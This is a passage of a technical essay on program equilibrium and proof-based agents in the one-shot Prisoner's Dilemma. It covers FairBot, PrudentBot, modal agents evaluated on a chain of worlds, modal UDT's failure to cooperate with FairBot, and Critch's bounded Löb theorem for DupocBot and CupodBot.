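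The two FairBots don't need to use the same formal system. One can search for proofs in PA+1 and the other in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, although these systems contradict each other. Both systems contain PA, so if PA proves that both bots cooperate, each bot's system proves it too, and both cooperate. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that both bots cooperate, and therefore they do.

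FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. PA has a short proof that CooperateBot always cooperates, and FairBot's rule requires only such a proof. FairBot gets 2, although it would get 3 by defecting, because its rule does not depend on payoffs.

### Modal agents

We can write FairBot's rule as a formula of the provability logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, which adds the symbol □ to ordinary propositional logic. *A primer on provability logic* explains that we can use GL in place of PA because GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic.

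Write X(Z) for "X cooperates with Z". Then X is a modal agent if there is a formula φ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

Here Y₁ to Yₙ are simpler modal agents, defined beforehand, and every variable in φ has to be inside a □. An agent of rank 0 refers to no other agents. An agent of rank 1 may refer to agents of rank 0, and so on. CooperateBot's formula is simply "true" and DefectBot's is "false". FairBot's is

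FB(Z) ↔ □Z(FB).

All three have rank 0.

Each match between modal agents has exactly one outcome because the variables in their formulas must be inside a □. The simulator M's formula has no □, so M against itself gives only p ↔ p, which doesn't determine an outcome. FairBot against itself gives p ↔ □p, and PA proves any sentence p for which it can prove this equivalence.

Barasz and colleagues also show that the outcome of a match depends only on the two agents' formulas, not on the rest of their source code. A modal agent must also treat two opponents alike if PA proves that they make the same move against every program. Extra spaces in an opponent's source code can change CliqueBot's move, so CliqueBot isn't a modal agent.

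### Computing a match on a chain of worlds

A computer can decide whether GL proves a formula. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast method for such problems, but the matches of interest have short formulas. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that computes matches between modal agents quickly enough to check the paper's examples.

We can also work out simple matches by hand, using a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. In each world, every sentence about the match is either true or false, and □φ is true in a world if φ is true in every earlier world.

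World 0 has no earlier worlds, so every sentence of the form □φ is true there, including □⊥, the claim that PA proves a contradiction. From world 1 onward □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false in world 0. PA proves the sentences about a match that are true in every world, PA+1 proves those that are true from world 1 onward, and PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, proves those that are true from world 2 onward. If all these systems are sound, the actual outcome of the match is the one the chain settles on.

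We can compute a match by starting at world 0 and working upward. Each agent's move in a world depends only on earlier worlds because every variable in its formula is inside a □. The procedure always ends because a sentence □φ that becomes false stays false in all later worlds, and a match involves only finitely many such sentences. Once none of them changes from one world to the next, nothing will change after that.

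For FairBot against itself, the formula is φ ↔ □φ.

- World 0: there are no earlier worlds, so □φ is true and FairBot cooperates.
- World 1: FairBot cooperated in world 0, so □φ is still true and FairBot cooperates.
- Nothing changed between worlds 0 and 1, so FairBot cooperates in every later world too.

FairBot therefore cooperates with itself. It does so even in world 0, so PA proves it, in agreement with Löb's theorem.

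Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates in world 0, where everything counts as provable. DefectBot defects in world 0, so FairBot defects from world 1 onward. FairBot therefore really defects, and PA+1 proves this but PA doesn't.

Some matches take longer to settle. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an encyclopedia page on these agents, includes a bot that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Here are its moves against FairBot:

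| World | FairBot | The other bot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D |
| 1 | D | D |
| 2 | D | C |
| 3 onward | D | C |

FairBot gets 3 and the other bot gets 0. PA+2 can prove that the other bot cooperates, but FairBot only looks for proofs in PA. So FairBot doesn't reciprocate cooperation that PA can't prove.

### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues think a good program should defect against CooperateBot. In their deliberately silly example, you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and infect people. The virus could mutate and make you much sicker, but it won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot, but you don't owe it to the virus to spread it in return. Many things affect us without predicting what we will do, and someone who follows FairBot's rule would make concessions to all of them. Announcing the paper on LessWrong, LaVictoire added that if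 you care about the other party's welfare, your payoffs should already reflect that, and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

An earlier design called Masquerade defected against CooperateBot, but failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found a better agent only once they had the program for computing matches. PrudentBot cooperates with X if X passes both of these tests:

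- The cooperation test: PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The DefectBot test: PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

Otherwise it defects. As a formula,

PB(Z) ↔ □Z(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬Z(DB)).

The condition ¬□⊥ expresses the extra axiom of PA+1. It is false only in world 0, so the DefectBot test ignores what happens there. In any given world, Z passes the cooperation test if it cooperated with PrudentBot in every earlier world, and the DefectBot test if it defected against DefectBot in every earlier world except world 0. PrudentBot's moves are as follows:

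| World | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | C | C | C |
| 2 onward | D | D | C | C |
| PrudentBot's payoff | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

DefectBot fails the cooperation test in world 1 because it defected in world 0.

CooperateBot always passes the cooperation test. It cooperates with DefectBot in world 1, so it fails the DefectBot test from world 2 onward. PrudentBot then defects and gets 3.

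FairBot defects against DefectBot from world 1 onward, so it always passes PrudentBot's DefectBot test. With only the cooperation test left, PrudentBot and FairBot each cooperate if PA proves that the other does, just as two FairBots would. By Löb's theorem, both cooperate.

The first column shows that PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot from world 1 onward. Another PrudentBot therefore passes the DefectBot test, and the two cooperate for the same reason.

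PrudentBot is unexploitable because of the cooperation test, again assuming that PA is sound.

### Why the DefectBot test needs PA+1

If we used PA for both tests, FairBot would fail the DefectBot test, because PA can't prove that it has no proof of "DefectBot cooperates".

The weakened PrudentBot would also fail its own test, because it cooperates with DefectBot in world 0 and the test would no longer ignore that world. So two weakened PrudentBots would defect against each other from world 1 onward.

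Using PA+1 for both tests doesn't help. The new bot would cooperate with DefectBot in worlds 0 and 1, but a PA+1 test ignores only world 0. The DefectBot test has to use a stronger system than the cooperation test because it must prove that the opponent's proof search fails.

PrudentBot is therefore more sensitive than FairBot to the formal system its opponent uses. For example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 cooperates with DefectBot in worlds 0 and 1 and defects from world 2 onward. PA+1 can't prove that this FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it, and both get 1. The original FairBot would have cooperated with the PA+1 version. Barasz and colleagues suggest using a much higher system PA+n for the DefectBot test. This lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs at no extra risk, since it still requires a proof that its opponent will cooperate with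 it. With PA+2, PrudentBot would cooperate with the PA+1 FairBot too.

Testing how the opponent plays against DefectBot can look arbitrary. A commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* called it "a little hacked", because what matters is how the opponent would respond if you yourself defected. The post's author proposed a bot that cooperates if PA proves two things:

- If PA proves that the bot cooperates, the opponent cooperates.
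- If PA proves that the bot defects, the opponent defects.

A problem arises in the match with FairBot. FairBot defects only if PA has no proof that its opponent cooperates. If PA proves that the opponent defects, we still have to assume that PA is consistent to conclude that it doesn't also prove that the opponent cooperates.

A theorem from 2014 implies that no repair of this kind can succeed. If a modal agent of rank 0 provably cooperates with FairBot, it also provably cooperates with CooperateBot. A rank-0 agent's formula has only one input, whether the opponent cooperates with it. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back. The input is then provably true, as it is for CooperateBot, so the agent must make the same move against both. Barasz and colleagues also show that letting the formula mention the agent's own move adds nothing.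 FairBot cooperates only if its opponent provably cooperates, so any modal agent that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot has to check how its opponent treats some third program, which need not be DefectBot.

### No best agent

Barasz and colleagues show that no program does at least as well as every other program against every opponent. For any program X, there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X gets at most 1 against this opponent, while a DefectBot with different source code gets 3.

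That opponent has to recognise X's text, which a modal agent can't do. But modal agents can reward or punish one another for how they treat third parties. If two modal agents play differently against some modal agent W, another modal agent can use a strong enough system PA+n to check how its opponent plays against W, and cooperate with only one of the two. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets only 1.

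PrudentBot dominates FairBot only for a limited set of opponents, although Arbital describes it as dominating FairBot. For example, one modal agent cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot passes this check and reaches mutual cooperation, while PrudentBot fails it and ends up in mutual defection. A commenter under LaVictoire's announcement constructed a series of similar opponents. Level 0 is CooperateBot, and each higher level copies what its opponent would do against the level below. PrudentBot gets 3 at level 0 and 1 at every higher level, while FairBot gets 2 at every level.

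Barasz and colleagues reply that we shouldn't expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, and that PrudentBot is good enough for the modal agents we should expect to meet. They have no formal version of this argument. It is fairly convincing for TrollBot, which rewards exploitable programs, but weaker for a program that checks how its opponents treat CooperateBot, since people often judge others by how they treat someone who trusts them.

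JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. A program could exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot and defecting against JustBot, for a payoff of 3. But PA can prove that JustBot and FairBot make the same move against every opponent. A modal agent therefore has to make the same move against both, so it can't exploit JustBot this way.

Some opponents also take too long to show that they are willing to cooperate. WaitFairBot with parameter K defects in worlds 0 to K. From world K+1 onward, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated in every earlier world from K onward. Let X be any modal agent that defects against DefectBot, and suppose this defection has settled by world n. If K is larger than n, X and WaitFairBot can't achieve mutual cooperation:

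1. Up to world K, WaitFairBot has played exactly like DefectBot.
2. X's move in world K depends only on earlier worlds, so X makes the same move as against DefectBot, which is D.
3. WaitFairBot therefore defects in world K+1 and in every later world, so X gets at most 1.

For any particular K, there is an unexploitable agent that does better. A FairBot that uses PA+(K+1) achieves mutual cooperation with that WaitFairBot. But the same FairBot fails to do so with WaitFairBots whose K is large enough, as does every other modal agent that defects against DefectBot.

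Barasz and colleagues left open whether a weaker but still useful definition of "best" might work. A later commenter on the Arbital page judged that the evidence suggests none does.

The situation is worse in games of pure conflict, such as matching pennies, where one player wins if the two moves match and the other wins if they differ. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that for any finite set of modal agents for one player, there is a modal agent for the other player that beats all of them. The proof relies on a modal agent's moves eventually settling along the chain, whatever the opponent does. Choosing a modal agent at random doesn't help much, because there are only countably many. Some finite set of them therefore accounts for almost all the probability, and the other player can beat that whole set. In equilibrium, both players would have to win with probability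 1, which is impossible, so no equilibrium exists.

### Can a population of FairBots last?

Another commenter under LaVictoire's announcement objected that equilibria between FairBots are unstable. The commenter imagined a population of programs that repeatedly play the one-shot game and whose code sometimes changes slightly. If one CliqueBot in a group changes, it gets at most 1 against the others instead of 2, so the change doesn't spread. But if a FairBot turns into a CooperateBot, it still gets 2 against FairBots. CooperateBots can therefore build up by chance until DefectBots can profit from them. The commenter expected the population to end up in mutual defection unless it formed a group of CliqueBots first.

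The commenter thinks PrudentBots would not solve the problem, even though they punish CooperateBots, which get 0 against them. In a population of PrudentBots, one can turn into a FairBot without lowering its payoff, and many exploitable programs pass both of PrudentBot's tests. For example, a program that defects only against the exact text of DefectBot cooperates with PrudentBot, but a DefectBot with an extra space in its code gets 3 against that program.

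Someone asked the commenter what sort of uncertainty would break cooperation between two FairBots but not between two CliqueBots, and why FairBot couldn't be changed to handle it. The commenter answered that FairBots and PrudentBots have the opposite problem, which is that they cooperate too much.

The objection is right that nothing stops CooperateBots from accumulating among FairBots. But it doesn't follow that the population ends in lasting defection. Let c, f and d be the shares of CooperateBots, FairBots and DefectBots, adding up to 1. With our payoffs, the average scores are:

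- CooperateBot: 2 − 2d
- FairBot: 2 − d
- DefectBot: 1 + 2c

DefectBots do better than FairBots only if CooperateBots outnumber FairBots (c > f). As DefectBots spread, CooperateBots do worse than FairBots and become scarcer relative to them. Once FairBots outnumber CooperateBots, DefectBots start to decline relative to FairBots. In a small population, the FairBots might die out by chance before that happens.

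Even then, mutual defection isn't stable by the commenter's own standard, which requires that a small deviation leave the deviator strictly worse off. A FairBot among DefectBots gets 1, the same as everyone else, and it gets 2 whenever it meets another FairBot. Cooperation could therefore return by chance, the same way the CooperateBots got in.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models populations of programs with replicator dynamics, in which a program's share grows if it scores above the average. In the paper's examples, the population can settle on cooperation when the programs read each other's source code, which is evidence that cooperation can prevail among a given set of programs. But standard replicator dynamics doesn't introduce new programs, and the drift objection depends on a steady supply of them.

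## Proof-based updateless agents against a copy and against FairBot

FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate because their rules specify when to do so. An updateless agent has only its payoffs and a way to find out what follows from each action, so it has to work out that cooperating gives it a higher payoff. In posts from 2014 and 2015, Slepnev and Fallenstein expressed such an agent in provability logic, which lets us test it against the same opponents on the same chain of worlds. It cooperates with an exact copy of itself but never reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot.

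### Modal UDT

The agent is called modal UDT, and it follows this rule:

1. Go through the payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff, go through the actions in a fixed order, and take the first action for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff".
2. If no such proof exists for any payoff and action, take a default action.

*From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to turn this program into formulas. Each question to the provability oracle becomes a □. The world program can run the agent, so the agent's move can appear outside a □ in the world's formula. But the world's outcome appears only inside a □ in the agent's formula, because the agent would start a regress if it ran the world program. As with FairBot, this restriction guarantees that each match has exactly one outcome.

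Modal UDT has no separate chicken rule, but testing the best payoff first has much the same effect, as it does for the agent in the 5-and-10 problem.

Benson-Tilsen works out exactly when a different search order does harm. Suppose an agent has two actions, tests the payoffs for each in a known order, and records the first one it can prove. Leaving ties aside, it takes the worse action exactly when the first payoff it tests for the better action is lower than both of these:

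- the worse action's true payoff
- the first payoff it tests for the worse action

In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent took the five-dollar bill because it tested 0 first for the ten and 5 first for the five. If it had tested 7 first for the ten, it would have taken the ten, even though 7 is also wrong. The bad outcome comes from Löb's theorem, which applies only if PA proves that a proof of "I won't take the ten" would make the agent leave the ten. This condition holds when the agent records 0 for the ten, because it then prefers the five, but the argument fails when it records 7, because it then prefers the ten.

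Modal UDT avoids this problem by testing the highest payoff first for every action. But Benson-Tilsen's result assumes that PA can prove the true payoff of the action the agent takes. This assumption is reasonable when the agent chooses between two bills on a table, but not when it faces an opponent that searches for proofs.

### The agent's eight tests

In the Prisoner's Dilemma there are four payoffs and two actions, so modal UDT checks up to eight statements. Cooperating can only give 2 or 0, and defecting can only give 3 or 1. PA can therefore prove "if I cooperate, I get 3" only by proving that the agent defects. Here are the tests for an agent that tries C before D:

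| Test | Statement | What PA has to prove | Move if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If C, then 3 | The agent defects | C |
| 2 | If D, then 3 | The agent or the opponent cooperates | D |
| 3 | If C, then 2 | If the agent cooperates, so does the opponent | C |
| 4 | If D, then 2 | The agent cooperates | D |
| 5 | If C, then 1 | The agent defects | C |
| 6 | If D, then 1 | If the agent defects, so does the opponent | D |
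| 7 | If C, then 0 | If the agent cooperates, the opponent defects | C |
| 8 | If D, then 0 | The agent cooperates | D |

An agent that tries D first runs the two tests in each pair in reverse order. Both versions default to D. On the chain of worlds, a test passes if its statement is true in every earlier world. The world-by-world results below are new, unpublished calculations from this definition.

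The agent plays well against opponents whose actions don't depend on it. Whichever action it tries first, it defects against CooperateBot for a payoff of 3 and against DefectBot for a payoff of 1.

### Against an exact copy

When modal UDT plays an exact copy of itself, the two agents have the same formula and make the same move in every world.

| World | Both try C first | Both try D first |
|---|---|---|
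| 0 | C | D |
| 1 | D | C |
| 2 onward | C | C |

In world 0 every test passes, so each agent takes whichever action it tries first. In world 1 the agents take the other action, because the moves in world 0 make "if I take it, I get 3" true. From world 2 onward, no test for a payoff of 3 passes. "If I cooperate, I get 2" is true in every world, so both agents cooperate and get 2.

We can reach the same result without the worlds. PA proves that the two moves are equal, so it proves "if I cooperate, I get 2". The agent could fail to cooperate only if it found a proof of another statement first. If it first proved "if I defect, I get 3", it would defect, its copy would defect too, and it would get 1, so PA would have proved a false statement. The other statements it could find first would also be false, so if PA is sound, the agent cooperates.

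Here a program carries out Rapoport's argument. By contrast, *Decision Theories* warns that a naive proof-searching agent might defect against itself if it finds spurious proofs. Extra spaces or renamed variables don't affect modal UDT, because they leave the formula unchanged.

Benson-Tilsen considers an agent that looks for proofs about what *any* program would get by taking a given action, instead of what the agent itself would get. In a problem where only the action matters, this gives the right payoffs and avoids spurious proofs. But the agent can't use logic to recognise its copies. If we replace the agent with a different program, its opponent is still a copy of the original agent, so the opponent's move no longer depends on the action under consideration.

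Modal UDT's cooperation with its copy is more fragile than it looks, though. Here is what happens when one agent tries C first and the other tries D first, with everything else the same:

| World | Agent that tries C first | Agent that tries D first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D |
| 1 | D | D |
| 2 | D | C |
| 3 | C | C |
| 4 onward | D | D |

All four combinations of moves occur in worlds 0 to 3. PA therefore can't rule out any of them, so it can't prove a payoff for either action. Both agents fall back on the default and get 1. Two FairBots by different authors would have cooperated, even if they used different formal systems. These two agents have the same payoffs and formal system, but they fail to cooperate because their authors listed the actions in different orders.

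### Against FairBot

To get 2 against FairBot, modal UDT needs PA to prove that it cooperates, but no such proof can exist:

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot.
2. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. PA can verify this, so PA proves that FairBot cooperates.
3. PA therefore proves "if I defect, I get 3".
4. The agent tests this statement in the first round of its search, and defects.
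5. PA has then proved something false, which is impossible if PA is sound.

The only statement that could come before "if I defect, I get 3" is "if I cooperate, I get 3". If the agent proved that statement, it would cooperate and not get 3, so PA would again have proved something false.

FairBot therefore defects. What the agent does depends on the order in which it tries its actions:

| World | Agent (C first) | FairBot | Agent (D first) | FairBot |
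|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | D | C |
| 1 | D | C | D | D |
| 2 | D | D | C | D |
| 3 | C | D | C | D |
| 4 onward | D | D | C | D |
| **Payoff** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

If the agent tries C first, all four combinations of moves again occur in the first four worlds. PA can't prove a payoff for either action, and the agent defects by default. (If its default were C, it would get 0.)

If the agent tries D first, it cooperates with a FairBot that defects. Mutual cooperation doesn't occur in any world, so PA proves "if I cooperate, I get 0". But PA can't prove "if I defect, I get 1", because that would require a proof that FairBot's search fails. The agent finishes its list having proved only the worst payoff, and takes the action that leads to it. This version of modal UDT is therefore exploitable in the sense used by Barasz and colleagues, even by FairBot, which isn't designed to exploit its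 opponents.

This last failure is easy to repair. A guarantee of the worst possible payoff is no reason to choose an action, so we can remove the tests for 0, which makes the agent defect by default. Alternatively, the agent can search for proofs in PA+1. FairBot defects from world 1 onward, so PA+1 proves that FairBot defects, and the agent defects too. Either repair raises the agent's payoff from 0 to 1.

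Neither repair can raise it to 2. The five-step argument still works if the agent uses any sound system that contains PA. Giving FairBot a stronger system doesn't help either. If FairBot's search succeeds, PA can check that finite fact, so the agent learns that FairBot cooperates, and the agent defects. PrudentBot cooperates only after two successful searches, so it defects against modal UDT for the same reason.

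Against FairBot, CooperateBot gets 2 without doing any reasoning, and another FairBot also gets 2. Modal UDT reasons correctly about its payoffs but gets at most 1.

### The cost of being unpredictable

Slepnev's 2011 agent, which has an explicit chicken rule, has the same problem. If its formal system S is sound, S can't prove which action the agent takes, so any opponent that requires a proof in S that the agent cooperates before cooperating itself will defect. FairBot and PrudentBot both require such a proof when S is PA.

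A stronger system can prove more about the agent, but a FairBot that used one still wouldn't find a proof of cooperation. If it did, the agent would verify that FairBot's search had succeeded, compare a payoff of 3 for defecting with 2 for cooperating, and defect. In the actual match with FairBot, PA proves no payoff for defecting, and the 2011 agent gives up without an answer.

Being unpredictable doesn't hurt the agent when it is choosing between two bills, because its payoff doesn't depend on what anyone can prove. Against FairBot, the agent would do best if PA could prove that it cooperates, but the chicken rule prevents such a proof. Slepnev listed as further work the question of what you would want other agents to prove about you.

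### When modal UDT is optimal

Fallenstein proved that modal UDT does as well as possible on a large class of problems. The theorem's hypotheses explain why playing against FairBot isn't in that class. A decision problem is *provably extensional* if GL proves that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. This formalizes the idea of a fair problem, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's action. Each action then has one true payoff, though it may be hard to determine.

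The theorem states that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best payoff available to any agent if it searches for proofs in PA+φ. In the proof, φ lists the true payoff of every action, so PA+φ proves that the best action leads to the best payoff. It can't first prove that some action leads to an even better payoff, because the agent would then take that action and not get that payoff, which would mean that PA+φ, a sound system, had proved something false.

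Stated like this, the theorem seems to put the answer into the axioms. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a version with weaker assumptions. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any other modal agent, provided that modal UDT's formal system can prove what the other agent does and what it gets. A comment under the post adds Fallenstein and Herreshoff's simplification that no special axioms are necessary. PA+n settles every relevant sentence once n is large enough, so modal UDT only needs a strong enough assumption of consistency. According to another comment, the result should also hold for the version with a chicken rule.

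The necessary n depends on the problem, and no single n is enough for all of them. The LessWrong user drnickbone described a way to build a fair problem that defeats any given decision theory, and Fallenstein stated it in provability logic. For a modal agent T, the problem pays 5 to an agent that does what T would do in this same problem and 10 to an agent that does something else. T gets 5, and an agent that always takes the other action gets 10. The problem is provably extensional because the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes.

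For example, let T be modal UDT with PA, choosing between actions 1 and 2 and trying action 1 first. On the chain of worlds, T takes action 1 in world 0, action 2 in world 1, and action 1 from world 2 onward. PA+2 therefore proves that T takes action 1. If modal UDT uses PA+2 in T's problem, it proves that action 2 yields 10 and takes that action. But we can build a similar problem that defeats that agent.

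A reader questioned whether this is really a failure of the decision theory, because the problem depends on a mathematical question that is slightly too hard for T, while T's competitor has unlimited time to think. If someone told T the answer, T would do just as well. I think the reader is right about the cause of the failure, and this fits the theorem, which guarantees optimality only for an agent whose formal system is strong enough for the problem. Randomising offers only partial protection. With N actions, the problem can reward whichever action T is least likely to take, so T wins with probability at most 1/N.

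The theorem doesn't cover matches with FairBot. FairBot responds to what PA can prove about the agent's move instead of running the agent and responding to the move itself, so two agents that both cooperate can get different payoffs. For example, CooperateBot gets 2, and modal UDT with D first gets 0.

LaVictoire and Herreshoff found that no optimality theorem can cover such problems. In Prisoner's Dilemma terms, compare FairBot with a reversed FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent *defects*. CooperateBot wins FairBot's cooperation, and DefectBot wins the reversed FairBot's. No modal agent that learns about its opponent only through proofs about payoffs can win both:

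1. In world 0 every □ is true, so the agent makes the same move against both opponents.
2. PA proves only what is true in every world, including world 0.
3. If that move is C, PA can't prove that the agent defects against the reversed FairBot. If it is D, PA can't prove that the agent cooperates with FairBot.

PA is consistent, so World 0 isn't the real world, but the agent's move there still determines which of the two opponents might cooperate with it.

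### Predicting the predictor

The match with FairBot is a form of the *agent-simulates-predictor* problem. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has limited reasoning power, and the agent can work out the prediction and so knows whether the second box contains the $1,000,000. In either case it gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the second box empty.

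In a proof-based version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the second box only if PA proves that the agent will take that box alone. The possible payoffs of $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0 have the same order as 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the match with FairBot, where taking one box corresponds to cooperating. Modal UDT uses only the order of its payoffs, so the earlier results apply here too. The second box is empty either way. The agent gets $1,000 if it considers taking one box before it considers taking both. If it considers them in the opposite order, it takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

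In Slepnev's slides, a similar rule takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The slides define the prediction as equivalent to the agent's action, so the prediction doesn't depend on a proof search. Modal UDT gets the $1,000,000 from a predictor that runs it, but not from one that has to prove what it will do.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* turns the problem into a two-player game. A commenter there agreed that stupidity can be an advantage, giving the example that a rock on a gas pedal beats any intelligent driver at chicken.

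Modal UDT does not avoid this trap, because it is updateless only about its observations. It chooses its policy without regard to what it has observed, but it still acts on everything that PA proves, and if FairBot cooperated, PA would prove it. In Counterfactual Mugging, Dai's agent pays even though it has seen the coin land heads. Similarly, to get 2 from FairBot, modal UDT would have to cooperate even though it could prove that defecting yields 3.

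### How the length of the search changes the result

When proof length is limited, the outcome depends on which player can search longer proofs. The agent searches proofs of up to m symbols, and FairBot searches proofs of up to k symbols. The agent considers payoffs from best to worst, as modal UDT does, and we assume that PA is sound.

First, let m be so much larger than k that the agent can learn what FairBot does by finding a proof that traces FairBot's entire search.

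1. If FairBot cooperated, the agent would prove "if I defect, I get 3" and defect. FairBot's proof that the agent cooperates would be false, so FairBot must defect.
2. The agent proves that FairBot defects, and therefore "if I defect, I get 1".
3. Any proof that led the agent to cooperate would promise it more than 0, which is all it would get. PA has no such proof, so the agent defects and gets 1.

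Now let k be so much larger than m that FairBot can find a proof that traces the agent's entire search. The agent may check every proof of up to m symbols, so k may have to be exponentially larger than m.

1. If the agent cooperates, FairBot finds a proof of this by tracing the agent's run, and cooperates too.
2. Suppose PA can prove step 1 in at most m symbols. This is plausible, because the proof needs only an upper bound on the agent's running time, not the details of the run. The agent can then prove "if I cooperate, I get 2".
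3. The agent can't first prove "if I defect, I get 3". If it did, it would defect, and FairBot would have to cooperate because of a false proof.
4. The agent cooperates, FairBot finds the proof, and both get 2.

The agent with the shorter search gets 2, and the one with the longer search gets 1. The oracle version of modal UDT resembles the agent with the longer search, because it can prove that FairBot found a proof whenever FairBot did. But a designer can't simply pick a small m, because the agent misses the proof in step 2 if m is too small, and the minimum depends on the opponent's code.

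## What survives when proofs have a length limit

FairBot, PrudentBot and modal UDT all rely on a provability oracle. A real program has to search for the proof itself, and without a limit it would search forever if no proof exists. It therefore checks every proof up to a limit of k symbols and then acts on the result.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch 2016; journal version 2019) showed that two copies of FairBot still cooperate when proofs have a length limit. PrudentBot is a harder case because it has to prove that another program's proof search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the limit.

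### What a budget changes

Critch measures proofs in symbols rather than lines, because a three-line proof is useless if one line is too long for any computer to store. Numbers are in binary, so writing down k takes about lg k symbols, where lg is the base-2 logarithm. For example, writing down a trillion takes 40 symbols.

Critch and colleagues study two programs with a budget:

- DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects. This is FairBot with a budget.
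- CupodBot(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it. Otherwise it cooperates.

The length limit matters even against DefectBot. No proof about DefectBot fits into 10 symbols, so CupodBot(10) finds no proof, cooperates and gets 0. When the limit is a billion symbols, or around 200,000 pages, CupodBot easily has room for the proof that DefectBot defects, so it defects too and gets 1.

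The earlier proof that two FairBots cooperate doesn't directly apply when proofs have a length limit. It relied on Löb's theorem, which in turn relied on three facts about provability, and using each of them takes up some of the allowed length. If φ has a proof of k symbols, PA can prove that this proof exists, but doing so may take more than k symbols. Joining a proof of χ → θ to a proof of χ gives a proof of θ about as long as both together. The resulting proof of cooperation could be too long for either program to find.

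### Löb's theorem with a budget

Critch keeps track of these costs. He assumes a formal system S, such as a version of PA, that can

- represent every computable function,
- write any number k in roughly lg k symbols, and
- introduce abbreviations, so that a long expression needs writing out only once.

Critch also uses a function E to bound the length of proofs about proofs. If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then S can prove □ₖφ, the statement that such a proof exists, in at most E(k) symbols. S must also be able to prove this about itself. He expected E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in practical proof systems, but gave only an estimate.

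Now let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(c · lg k) for every constant c. The bounded theorem is:

*If S proves "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)", then there is a threshold k̂ such that S proves "for every k above k̂, p(k)".*

The proof needs a second length g(k), which grows faster than lg k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k). If E(k) is proportional to k and f(k) = k, then g(k) = √k works. As in the original proof, there is a self-referring statement, here ψ(k), which is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".

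1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. S can prove that it does, in at most E(g(k)) symbols.
2. Combining these two proofs with the definition of ψ(k) gives a proof of p(k). Its length is at most g(k) + E(g(k)), plus some multiple of lg k.
3. For large k this total is less than f(k), so p(k) follows from the theorem's hypothesis.
4. S can carry out steps 1 to 3 for all large k at once. It therefore proves "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)", which is ψ(k) itself.
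5. The proof in step 4 has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only some multiple of lg k symbols. For large k, ψ(k) therefore does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
6. From steps 4 and 5, p(k) holds for all large k, and S can prove this too.

Step 5 establishes that the budget is large enough. A single proof covers every large k, so doubling the budget adds only a few symbols to the proof that has to fit inside it.

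### Copies of DupocBot and CupodBot

Let p(k) be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". S can prove from the source code that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, because DupocBot(k) cooperates if it finds a proof of p(k). This is the theorem's hypothesis with f(k) = k, so for large enough k both programs cooperate and get 2 each.

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, in several audiences, to predict what the programs would do. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% predicted defection. Their usual reason was that each program would need a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on, which no finite length limit would allow. The self-referring statement ψ(k) makes this endless nesting unnecessary.

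For CupodBot, let p(k) be "CupodBot(k) defects against its copy". Its code also gives □ₖp(k) → p(k), so for large k both copies defect and get 1 each. This matches the earlier result for the version without a budget. When k is too small for the relevant proofs, two DupocBots defect and two CupodBots cooperate instead.

Unlike CupodBot, DupocBot cooperates with its copy. This is surprising because, if S is sound, CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it, while DupocBot sometimes does. DupocBot is also unexploitable, like FairBot, so two DupocBots with a large enough budget form a program equilibrium.

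Critch uses this pair to question causal decision theory, under which an agent compares the effects its acts would cause. If the two programs run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment, neither move can affect the other, so each program would seem to do better by printing D. But if S is sound, no program can print D while a DupocBot playing against it prints C, so the payoff of 3 that causal reasoning predicts isn't available.

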